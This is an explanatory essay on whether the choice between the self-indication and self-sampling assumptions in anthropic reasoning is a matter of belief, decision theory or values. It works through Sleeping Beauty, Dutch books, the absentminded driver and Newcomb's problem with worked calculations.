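# Is the choice between SIA and SSA a matter of decision theory or of values?

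## What are SIA and SSA, and what is disputed about choosing between them?

The self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) are rival rules for anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist, are awake, or occupy one of several positions they can't tell apart. The two rules give the same answers to most everyday questions. They differ, sometimes enormously, when the number of observers depends on the thing in doubt, as when a coin toss determines how many people there will be. Most philosophers who write about SIA and SSA treat the choice between them as a question about what to believe. Others hold that it depends on how an agent makes decisions, or that it is part of what the agent values, so that two agents could differ over the rules just as two people can want different things.

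*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), which shaped much of the current debate, starts from selection effects. Someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, learns little about the smallest fish in the pond if the net cannot hold anything shorter. An observation selection effect is a similar bias that arises because every observation needs an observer. For example, if intelligent life evolved anywhere, whoever asks how common it is will live on, or have ancestors from, a planet where it evolved, even if almost no planets are like that. The fact that it evolved on Earth therefore cannot show that it evolves often. Few people dispute this. The dispute over SIA and SSA starts with whether a person's own existence is evidence about how many observers there are.

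### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Much of the debate uses a single puzzle, which Elga (2000) presented to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin lands heads, that is her only waking. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) should she then have in heads?

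Elga sets out two quick answers. The first is that Beauty should say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing, having known all along that the researchers would wake her. The second is that she should say 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. People who give the first answer are called halfers, and people who give the second are called thirders. Elga is a thirder, and he stresses that his argument does not depend on how Beauty should bet.

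Bostrom's incubator is a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which nobody exists before the coin toss. Heads creates one person in a closed room, and tails creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. The arithmetic is the same, with rooms in place of days. But nobody in the incubator has an earlier credence to hold on to, so halfers can no longer point out that Beauty knew she would wake. The two people in the tails world also have no shared past that would give them an obvious reason to care about each other, whereas most of us assume that Monday's Beauty wishes Tuesday's Beauty well. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, regards these problems as versions of one another that differ in how much the copies care about each other's welfare.

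### The two rules

Both rules start from possible worlds and their prior probabilities. A world is a full description of what there is, except that it leaves out which inhabitant you are. Its prior is the probability that an outsider would give it without using the fact that they exist. For Beauty, the heads world and the tails world each have a prior of 1/2. Let n(w) be the number of observers in world w who have exactly your evidence.

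SIA is the rule of reasoning as if you were picked at random from all the observers you might be, across every world that is still possible. A world with twice as many candidates gets twice the weight:

P(w) ∝ prior(w) × n(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". One calculates the product for every world, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

SSA needs a second count. Someone who uses SSA picks a reference class, a set of observers that includes her, and treats herself as a random draw from the members of that class who exist in whichever world is actual. Call the number of members N(w). She begins with the priors, and then asks how likely a random member of the class would be to have the evidence that she has:

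P(w) ∝ prior(w) × n(w)/N(w)

Carlsmith (2022) writes the two rules in essentially this form in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford thesis that defends SIA. In Bayesian terms, the last factor in each formula is a likelihood, which measures how strongly a world predicts the observation "I have this evidence". Under SSA the likelihood is n/N, an ordinary probability, while under SIA it is n, which can be greater than 1 and so has meaning only as a ratio between worlds.

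An observer here is a person at a particular time. If we counted only whole lives, neither formula would apply to Beauty, who is one woman with two wakings. Bostrom also counts this way in *Anthropic Bias*, where he replaces SSA with a "Strong" version that draws at random from observer-moments. SIA and SSA both divide a world's weight equally among the observers in it who might be you, so they give the same split of the tails world between Monday and Tuesday.

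In Beauty's case, one waking fits her evidence in the heads world and two do in the tails world. SIA weights the worlds by 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. SSA uses the fraction of the reference class that has her evidence. If the reference class is all of Beauty's wakings in the experiment, that fraction is 1/1 in the heads world and 2/2 in the tails world, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

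| Beauty's probability for | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (and so Monday) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Monday, whatever the coin | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The bottom row shows a difficulty for halfers. The Monday waking happens however the coin lands, so the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss it. A halfer who learns that it is Monday and updates in the ordinary way then has credence 2/3 that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. Yamada's *Beauty, Odds, and Credence* defends a third position, that of double halfers, who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 both on waking and on learning that it is Monday. Double halfers give the answer that most people want in both cases, but they must explain why ruling out Tuesday doesn't change their credence in heads.

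### What belongs in the reference class

SSA requires a choice of reference class, and its answer can depend heavily on that choice. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle. On tails he creates ten humans in white rooms. You find yourself a human in a white room. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, a random member has your evidence with probability 1/10 on heads and 1 on tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/11. If it excludes them, every member has your evidence on either outcome, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. SIA gives 1/11 whether or not the reference class includes chimpanzees.

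Something similar happens to Beauty. Suppose that ten other people are awake however the coin lands, that all of them know they are not Beauty, and that she includes them in her reference class anyway. The fractions become 1/11 for heads and 2/12 for tails, and her credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 6/17, or about 0.35. With more bystanders, it drops further towards the thirder's 1/3. Armstrong calls this puzzling, since the boundaries of the class can look rather arbitrary.

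An obvious way out is to use the smallest class, which contains only observers with exactly your evidence. Then N(w) equals n(w), the fraction is 1 in every world that contains at least one such observer, and SSA only rules out the worlds that contain none. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) treats this minimal-class version as a separate rule and contrasts it with the version whose class includes every observer-moment. For Beauty, the minimal class gives the double halfers' figures. Learning that it is Monday doesn't change her credence in heads, because exactly one waking in each world fits the evidence "I am awake and it is Monday".

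Another of Carlsmith's cases shows a problem with the minimal class. God creates ten people whichever way the coin falls. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, and on tails, all ten get red. You see that yours is red, which is surely evidence for tails. Under SIA, and under SSA with all ten people in the class, the probability of heads falls to 1/11. Under SSA with the minimal class, it stays at 1/2, because somebody was going to see a red jacket in either case. Likewise, if the universe is so large that someone somewhere makes every possible observation, a scientist who uses the minimal class cannot treat the result on her own instrument as evidence about which of two such universes she lives in. Carlsmith reports that this was a central reason for Bostrom to want a wider class. The objection has not settled the dispute, since the 2024 essay still expresses some sympathy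 for the minimal class.

The name "SIA" also has two uses. Bostrom's SIA is a premise added to SSA: given that you exist, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. It multiplies each world's weight by N(w). SSA then multiplies by n(w)/N(w), so the N(w) terms cancel and n(w) remains. Armstrong uses "SIA" for this combination of Bostrom's SIA and SSA, because most people in the field now use the name that way. The cancellation also explains why SIA gives the same answer for every reference class that includes all the states the observer might be in. Carlsmith thinks this presentation undersells the rule, because someone who simply counts the people in her own situation doesn't need a reference class and so has no N(w) to cancel.

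### An embarrassment for each side

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are left with two theories that fit all the evidence equally well. In Bostrom's wording, which *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* reproduces, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers on one theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to test the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true. Retellings change the figures, but the conclusion remains absurd. Even if the experiment goes ahead and favours the smaller universe by a thousand to one, the philosopher's odds on the larger one are still a billion to one.

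SIA weights a world by n, the number of observers with your evidence, so extra observers who could not be you add nothing to n. Armstrong points out that if each universe contains exactly one presumptuous philosopher, who can tell himself apart from everyone else, then he should find the two theories equally likely. The objection therefore works only if the larger universe contains vastly more people in the philosopher's own position, though in practice a universe that large might well contain them.

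SSA leads to the Doomsday argument when the reference class is all humans, past and future. Carlsmith's version has two hypotheses, one on which about 200 billion humans will ever live and another on which about 200 trillion will. On either hypothesis, only one person has exactly your evidence. If ordinary evidence about risks such as nuclear war and pandemics leaves you 10% confident in the short future and 90% confident in the long one, SSA weights them at 0.1 divided by 200 billion and 0.9 divided by 200 trillion. The ratio is about 111 to 1, so the probability of the short future rises from 10% to just over 99%. You have learned nothing new about the risks, and the whole shift comes from the thought that you would be an unusually early human if the future were long. Under SIA the probability stays at 10%, because the number of people in your position is the same on both hypotheses. It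 also stays at 10% under SSA with the minimal reference class.

### From credences to choices

The problems above concern belief, though the Presumptuous Philosopher seems most foolish when he starts to bet. Getting from a credence to a bet requires a decision theory, and anthropic cases are awkward for decision theories because they involve copies. Suppose the researchers offer Beauty the same bet every time she wakes. If the coin landed tails, she gets the offer twice, and since she cannot tell the two occasions apart, she will presumably answer the same way both times. Armstrong calls such decisions linked. Linking restricts which combinations of choices can occur. When exact copies face the same offer, one cannot accept while the other refuses.

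Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. When Beauty takes the bet on Monday, she causes only Monday's gain or loss. Yamada, whose version puts the second waking on Wednesday, explains that Beauty has evidence that if she loses on Monday she will lose again on Wednesday, but placing the first bet does not cause her to place the second. A causal decision theorist therefore leaves the other bet out of the expected-value calculation, even though she can foresee it.

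Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. If Beauty accepts the bet now, that is strong evidence that she also accepts it at her other waking, if there is one. An evidential decision theorist considers what her choice indicates about her copies' choices as well as what it causes, so she counts two bets if the coin landed tails.

Followers of CDT and EDT, in their usual forms, make each choice using the credences they have at that moment. An updateless agent instead works out which policy, or general rule of action, has the highest expected value as judged before the experiment begins (the ex ante optimal policy), and follows it when the time comes. If Beauty is updateless, she asks on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, how she would like to respond to offers during the week, and then responds that way. *In defense of anthropically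 updating EDT* notes that, as a result, an agent using updateless EDT acts the same way whichever anthropic rule shapes its beliefs. In the incubator, the updateless agent has to adopt the standpoint of a planner who never existed, and whether this is sensible is disputed.

An agent also needs a way to value outcomes, and when the number of people varies between outcomes, it matters how the agent combines their wellbeing. Total utilitarians value a population by the sum of its members' wellbeing, while average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of members. Suppose everyone in the incubator has a wellbeing of 10. The total is then 10 in the heads world and 20 in the tails world, but the average is 10 in both. A total utilitarian therefore counts a small gift to every inhabitant twice as much in the tails world as in the heads world, while an average utilitarian counts it equally in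 both.

SIA multiplies by a number of observers, and SSA divides by such a number. The resemblance to these two rules is a large part of why people have thought that the choice between SIA and SSA might be a choice about value.

### What kind of question is it?

On the traditional view, choosing between SIA and SSA is a question about belief. Elga asks to what degree Beauty *ought* to believe that the coin landed heads, and he expects one correct answer. Carlsmith, in the same tradition, grants that a follower of SIA can behave in ways she would have wanted to rule out beforehand. But he thinks that any fix needed should come from decision theory, which should not be conflated with epistemology. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues more sharply that it would be strange for people to adjust their beliefs about the world to complement their view of how they ought to act, or according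 to whether they are selfish. On this view, a thirder and a halfer with the same evidence really do disagree, and learning what they care about would not settle who is right.

Others think that decision theory settles the choice. An evidential decision theorist already gives extra importance to worlds with many copies of herself, since she counts all of their linked decisions when she acts. If she also raises her credence in those worlds because they contain many copies, she seems to count the copies twice. A causal decision theorist counts only her own act, so raising her credence in this way doesn't lead to double counting. On this view, evidential decision theorists should give up SIA-style updating and causal decision theorists should keep it.

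Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a method for choosing actions from non-anthropic probabilities, linked decisions and the agent's values, without using anthropic credences. From it he concludes that whether an agent acts like a follower of SIA or of SSA is "down to how copies value each other's goals". This conclusion is about behaviour, but a bolder thesis, from an exchange on an online forum, is that the anthropic principle itself is one of an agent's values and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers it. *General purpose intelligence* states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If the bolder thesis is right, a very intelligent agent might favour SIA or SSA in the same way that it might favour paperclips or postage stamps.

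A last possibility is that there is no separate question to classify. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* proposes that a person think of herself as all of her copies at once. On this view, Beauty is present at every waking that fits her evidence, so she need not wonder which one is hers and can use the ordinary prior of 1/2 for the coin. This is the halfer's answer, but it doesn't depend on a random draw from a reference class. Armstrong partly holds this view as well as the previous one. He argues that probability is the wrong tool for such problems because the usual arguments for having precise credences don't settle the choice between SIA and SSA. His simplest example is long-run frequencies. The halfer is right about the frequency of heads per experiment and the thirder is right about the frequency per waking, but these frequencies give Beauty no basis for choosing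 which one to use.

The word "axiology" has two senses in this part of the debate. In philosophy it means the theory of what is good, or of which states of affairs are better than others. Total and average utilitarianism are axiologies in this sense. Philosophers argue about which is correct, and many think at least one of them is false. In forum discussions the word often means whatever a particular agent happens to value. One of Armstrong's imagined Beauties cares only about a single cause, which might be the number of paperclips in the world or the arrival of the Messiah. That is an axiology in the forum sense, and nobody would try to refute it. So the claim that SIA and SSA belong to axiology could mean that the choice between them depends on which theory of the good is true, in which case an agent could get it wrong, or that the choice is a matter of what the agent happens to value,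 like a preference for paperclips.

People who say that the choice is a matter of values may also mean any of three things: that agents can differ over SIA and SSA, that one can redescribe an agent's behaviour so that either rule fits it, or that no agent who adopts either rule is making a mistake. The first two don't imply the third. Suppose a gambler has watched a fair roulette wheel land on black five times and now backs red at slightly poor odds, because he thinks that red is due. Some clever people bet this way, so agents can certainly differ over the chances of a fair wheel. One could also redescribe his bet, since someone who knew the chances but enjoyed backing red would place the same one. The gambler is still mistaken, because past spins don't change the chances of the next one.

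The claim that agents can differ over SIA and SSA is close to obvious, since there are able philosophers among both thirders and halfers. The claim about redescription also has solid support. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA will generally act as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA does, so someone who sees only the actions cannot tell which combination produced them. Showing that nobody is mistaken would take a further argument that, once an agent's values, decision theory and non-anthropic probabilities are fixed, no further fact could make Beauty's credence in heads right or wrong.

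## Does an agent's decision theory settle which principle it should use?

Simple values make it easier to see what an agent's decision theory contributes. Suppose Beauty wants as much money as possible when the experiment ends, and gains and losses on different days add up. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

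Her answer depends on how confident she is of tails, and on how many coupons she thinks she is buying if the coin did land tails. A causal decision theorist counts only the coupon in front of her, so she values it at exactly her credence in tails. That comes to 2/3 of a pound if she uses SIA and 1/2 if she uses SSA. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys now, and the coin landed tails, she also buys on the other day. At a price of x she expects to lose x on heads and to gain 2(1 − x) on tails. If she uses SSA, her expected gain is

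½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive at any price below 2/3. If she uses SIA, it is

⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) = (4 − 5x)/3

which is positive at any price below 4/5.

| Pairing | Credence in tails | Coupons she counts on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and SIA | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| EDT and SSA | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| CDT and SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| EDT and SIA | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |

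The reference class for SSA here is Beauty's own wakings, and the minimal class gives the same prices.

On Sunday, Beauty can work out which of these prices to accept. She gives tails a probability of 1/2 and knows that she will buy one coupon on heads and two on tails, so her calculation is the same as the evidential halfer's. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to buy at any price up to £2/3. An evidential thirder who buys at £0.75 loses £0.75 on heads and makes £0.50 on tails, an average loss of £0.125. The causal halfer turns down coupons at £0.60, even though she would lose £0.60 on heads and make £0.80 on tails, an average gain of £0.10.

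If a world contains n wakings, SIA multiplies its weight by n when Beauty forms her credences, and EDT multiplies it by n when she adds up the outcomes correlated with her choice. The ex ante calculation multiplies by n only once. An agent who combines EDT with SIA multiplies twice, and an agent who combines CDT with SSA doesn't multiply at all. With a thousand wakings on tails, the evidential thirder gives tails a million times the weight of heads, while the best policy gives it a thousand times the weight. To match the best policy, an agent therefore has to count her copies either in her anthropic beliefs or in her counterfactuals (her view of what would be different if she chose differently), but not in both.

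### Two Dutch books

An average loss of an eighth of a pound is a minor problem, but a Dutch book looks more serious. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose the agent money whatever happens, even though she thinks each bet is favourable when she accepts it. Philosophers have used Dutch books against both halfers and thirders, and Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains why both kinds of argument can succeed.

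If an agent doesn't know how the betting works, a Dutch book against her shows only her ignorance. Joseph Halpern's attempt to trap thirders fails for this reason. His bookie sells Beauty a bet on Sunday that pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails, and another after she wakes that costs $20 on heads and pays $10 on tails. If the bookie offers the later bet only on Monday, Beauty can infer the day from the offer, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she declines. If he offers it at every waking, she comes out $5 ahead on tails. He can guarantee her a loss only by misleading her about when he will offer the second bet.

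Christopher Hitchcock avoids this problem by having the bookie sleep under the same rules as Beauty and offer a bet whenever the two of them wake, so he never knows anything that she doesn't. The table gives Hitchcock's book and the one that Briggs built in reply, in dollars. It omits a small amount added to each bet, which makes the bet slightly better than fair to the agent it is meant to exploit.

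| Book | Coin | Sunday bet | Bet at each waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's, against CDT and SSA | Heads | −15 | +10 | −5 |
| | Tails | +15 | −10, twice | −5 |
| Briggs's, against EDT and SIA | Heads | +15 | −20 | −5 |
| | Tails | −15 | +5, twice | −5 |

Everyone accepts the Sunday bets, since on Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, a causal halfer sees the waking bet as an even chance of winning or losing $10, so the added sweetener is enough to make her accept. An evidential halfer sees an even chance of winning $10 or losing $20, so she refuses the bet and avoids the sure loss. Frank Arntzenius had already noticed that a Dutch book of this kind works only against halfers who are also causal decision theorists.

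In Briggs's Dutch book, an evidential thirder values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 2 × 5, or exactly zero, so the sweetener again leads her to accept. She is then certain to lose about $5. Agents with the other three pairings reject the waking bet. The causal thirder counts only one win of $5 on tails and values the bet at about −$3.33. The evidential halfer values it at −$5, and the causal halfer at −$7.50.

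These books add less to the coupon example than their guaranteed losses suggest. In both books, the waking bets alone cost Beauty $5 on average, judged from Sunday, and the Sunday bet only evens out the loss between heads and tails. The coupon example already showed the underlying fault, which is that two of the four pairings give the tails world the wrong weight.

Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books. Let X(w) be what a bet pays at each waking in world w. Both kinds of agent accept exactly those bets for which the sum of prior(w) × n(w) × X(w) over all worlds is positive. The causal thirder gets the factor n(w) from her credences, and the evidential halfer gets it by counting the linked bets. A bettor who used the ordinary prior and bet only once in each world, for stakes n(w) times as large, would accept the same bets and end up with the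 same money. By a standard result, nobody can make a Dutch book against such a bettor as long as she updates in the ordinary way, so nobody can make one against the original agents either. The proof assumes that Beauty acts alike whenever she has the same evidence, and that accepting a bet tells her nothing about the coin.

This proof protects only halfers who use the minimal reference class. Kai Draper and Joel Pust made a Dutch book against halfers who follow David Lewis, and who therefore raise their credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. For example, suppose a bookie sells Beauty a bet on Sunday that loses her $15 on heads and wins her $15 on tails. On Monday he tells her the day and offers a bet that wins her $10 on heads and loses her $20 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 2/3. If she takes both bets, she loses $5 either way. EDT doesn't help her, because once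 she knows the day there is only one bet to count.

Briggs reaches the same pairings by asking which credences are most accurate. Suppose Beauty's credence in heads is p, and her error at each waking is (1 − p)² if the coin landed heads and p² if it landed tails. If we add up the errors at all her wakings, the expected total is ½(1 − p)² + p², which is smallest at p = 1/3. If we average the errors within each world, the expected average is ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is smallest at p = 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should care about the total and evidential decision theorists about the average. An evidential decision theorist already treats her error now as a sign of the same error at her other waking, so adding up the errors would count them twice. This argument applies the betting argument's reasoning to errors instead of money, so it gives someone who rejected that reasoning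 no new reason to accept it.

### Imperfect recall in general

Sleeping Beauty is what game theorists call a decision problem of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something she once knew. The best-known other example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absentminded driver. His road home at night has two exits. The first leads somewhere unpleasant (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

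If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, which gets him to the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth ½ × 4 = 2. He is tempted to abandon his plan, although his tastes haven't changed and he has learned nothing he didn't expect to learn. As Battigalli (1997) puts it, an ex ante optimal plan need not be time consistent.

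Now suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. The expected value of the whole trip is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Suppose a causal decision theorist who uses SIA expects to follow this policy. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so when he reaches an exit, his credence is 3/5 that it is the first and 2/5 that it is the second. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so overall it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is therefore indifferent between leaving and driving on, and has no reason to depart from the policy. An evidential decision theorist who uses SSA chooses the p that would be the best news about the trip as a whole, which is also 2/3.

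The other two pairings also miss the optimum here, which is an average payoff of 1.33. A causal halfer settles on a 0.74 probability of driving on, for an average payoff of about 1.32. An evidential thirder settles on a probability of 0.53, for an average of about 1.28.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal decision theorist using SIA can stably follow any ex ante optimal policy in problems where every linked decision belongs to an exact copy. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that the policies such an agent can stably follow are exactly those that no small shift towards any action would improve, judged ex ante. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this theorem. It holds because, when an agent makes some action slightly more likely, the change in ex ante value is the sum of the effects at each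 point where she acts, weighted by how often she expects to be there. She uses CDT to calculate the effects and SIA to calculate the weights.

A similar result holds for evidential halfers. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study two kinds of equilibrium, one pairing CDT with a general form of thirding and the other pairing EDT with a general form of double halving. An equilibrium is a policy that an agent has no incentive to deviate from once she expects to follow it. Every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium of both kinds.

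But a policy can be an equilibrium without being optimal. An example is a small version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it. Suppose that Beauty wakes twice for certain and can press a button each time. She receives £10 if she presses it at both wakings, nothing if she presses it at only one, and £6 if she never presses it. A causal decision theorist who expects never to press it reasons that pressing it now would mean pressing only once and getting nothing. She therefore doesn't press it and receives £6, even if she uses SIA. An evidential decision theorist expects to make the same choice at both wakings, so she presses it. But she can also end up with £6 if one waking is in a red room and the other in a blue room, and she treats what she does in the other room as given.

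Traps like this arise only when the payoffs from different wakings interact. Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that when the payoffs simply add up, as they did for the coupon, a causal thirder always does as well as possible ex ante, while a halfer sometimes does not. When payoffs interact, the theorems show only that an agent with a good pairing has no reason to leave the best policy once she is following it, not that she will find it.

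Tewolde and colleagues prove that computing an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They prove the same about finding the equilibria of evidential halfers. Finding the equilibria of causal thirders is a problem in a different complexity class, and an agent can look for them by gradient descent, that is, by making small improvements until none is left. So an agent with limited computing power may have a practical reason to use CDT with SIA, even though she may end up with only the £6.

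### When the copies don't match the evidence

EDT with minimal-class SSA gives good results when the people who share the agent's evidence are the same people whose choices are correlated with hers. Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty case shows how easily these two groups can differ. While the researchers toss the coin, a friend of Beauty's rolls a die. If the result is odd, he leaves red paper where she will see it on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday. If it is even, he swaps the colours. Seeing the colour gives her no information about the coin or the day, so it should not matter.

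The colour does matter for a halfer with the minimal class. There are four worlds, one for each combination of heads or tails with odd or even, and each starts with a probability of 1/4. When Beauty sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because in that world she only ever sees blue. She can't rule out either tails world, because she sees both colours in each. Her credence in heads therefore drops to 1/3, as it would have if she had seen blue. Briggs adds that Beauty doesn't need a friend for this. She can carry a coin in her pocket and toss it ten times whenever she wakes, which almost guarantees that no two of her wakings are alike, and her credence in heads will then be close to 1/3.

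Suppose this halfer follows EDT. Her Tuesday self may be looking at paper of a different colour, but she has no reason to think that the colour will affect her decision. If she takes her choice on seeing red as a sign of what she does on seeing blue, she counts two bets on tails. Seeing the paper has also lowered her credence in heads to 1/3, so she will pay up to 4/5 for the coupon and is certain to lose $5 to Briggs's Dutch book, as any evidential thirder is. Conitzer made a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, both halfers and thirders. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, its basic idea is that an agent's decision points can differ in details that are irrelevant to the decision. A causal decision theorist who uses SIA is safe, since her credence in heads is 1/3 whether or not she sees any paper, and she counts one bet.

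An appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* tries to show that the mismatch can also go the other way. It adds a bet to Carlsmith's case in which red jackets go to one of ten people at random if a coin lands heads and to all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in red may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. You find yourself in red, and with the minimal reference class your credence in heads stays at 1/2. If you then treat the other nine as having the same thoughts but deciding independently, you count only your own winnings and losses, and the deal looks good for any C above zero. Before the coin toss, however, you had a 1/20 chance of collecting and a 1/2 chance of paying, so the deal was bad unless C was more than 9. An agent who declines to update in order to avoid counting her copies twice may therefore fail to count them at all. The essay claims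 only that people with exactly the same evidence and thoughts could plausibly decide differently, and even this is open to doubt.

The rule "evidential decision theorists should be halfers" holds for exact copies but for little else. An agent who wants the ex ante optimum has to match her updating to the other choices she treats as linked to her own, and the colour of a piece of paper can change whether her updating matches those choices.

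### Can new beliefs rescue CDT?

The pairings also apply to Newcomb's problem, the standard objection to CDT. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under CDT, you should take both, since nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. Under EDT, you should take only the closed box, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

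Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist can reach the ex ante optimal policy by changing her beliefs about who and where she is. The predictor might work by simulating her, and she might be the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box. If her credence in being the simulation is 1/2, the expected value of taking one box exceeds that of taking two by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

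Newcomb's problem becomes a version of Sleeping Beauty if the predictor is right only 75% of the time. We can suppose that it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box on heads. The agent then makes one decision on heads and two on tails, so her credence that she is the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA. If the open box holds $1,000, either credence is enough to make a causal decision theorist leave it. If it holds $400,000, taking one box still has the higher expected value before the toss, at $750,000 against $650,000. But a causal decision theorist who uses SIA weighs 1/3 × $1,000,000 against 2/3 × $400,000 and takes one box, while one who uses SSA weighs 1/4 × $1,000,000 against 3/4 × $400,000 and takes both.

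Cooper and colleagues extend this method by describing each predictor or twin with a function that gives its policy in terms of the agent's own. If the function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, they can replace the predictor or twin exactly with simulations of the agent. If it is merely continuous, simulations can approximate the predictor or twin as closely as they like. If it is differentiable, they can avoid simulations by using a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which sets the agent's credence in "being" the predictor or twin partly by how strongly its policy responds to small changes in hers. Under this rule, a causal decision theorist can stably follow every ex ante optimal policy.

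As before, she can also stably follow worse policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that makes her forget and faces the decision twice. The method requires Dorothea to give a credence of 6/7 to being a simulation inside Theodora's head. Two of the policies she can then stably follow are cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy available and worth about 2.19 to her, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst of all and worth about 1.68. Always defecting would have been worth 2.08.

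The method also fails outright in some cases. It needs twins and predictors that randomise independently each time they act. Cooper and colleagues also prove that if the twins' or predictors' policies can jump in response to a tiny change in the agent's, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make the ex ante optimal policy available to a causal decision theorist. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in situations that can't arise.

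Adding an extra simulation whose output the twin ignores changes how likely Dorothea should think it is that she is a simulation, but it doesn't change her possible policies. If many different credences lead CDT to equally good results, those results can't determine which one she should hold. The proofs show that an agent who wants CDT to give good results can usually find beliefs that make it do so, but they give her no separate reason to think those beliefs are true.

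### Does updating count the evidence twice?

Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* is the best-known statement of the complaint that evidential decision theorists who use SIA count their copies twice. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* quotes and answers it. In Christiano's example, you give a mathematical statement a probability of 1/2, and then a calculator that is 99% reliable tells you that it is true. Christiano thinks it is clear that you should bet at 99% odds.

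Combining SIA with EDT can make you bet too much. Suppose a hundred copies of you each ask a calculator whether a statement is true, and you start out 50% confident that it is. Exactly one calculator gives the wrong answer, and you care equally about what happens to every copy. If the statement is true, 99 copies see "true", and if it is false, only one does. Under SIA, seeing "true" raises your credence to 99%. If you follow EDT, you also reason that every copy who sees "true" will bet as you do, so you are deciding for 99 people if the statement is true and for one if it is false. You therefore multiply the 99 to 1 odds by another 99 and will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, though a policy of risking more than $99 loses money on average.

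SSA with all the copies in the reference class leads to the same bet, because it also gives you a credence of 99%. Only the minimal reference class avoids this bet. Somebody sees "true" in both kinds of world, so your credence stays at 1/2, and the 99 to 1 odds come from EDT alone. You now bet correctly, but you have read the display of a calculator that is 99% reliable and claim to be no more confident than before. This is the complaint about the scientist and her instrument from the previous section, and an evidential decision theorist who wants to bet well has to accept it. Christiano's objection assumes that the only reason to want anthropic credences is the bets they lead to. Someone who grants this won't mind the credence of 1/2, but most other people will.

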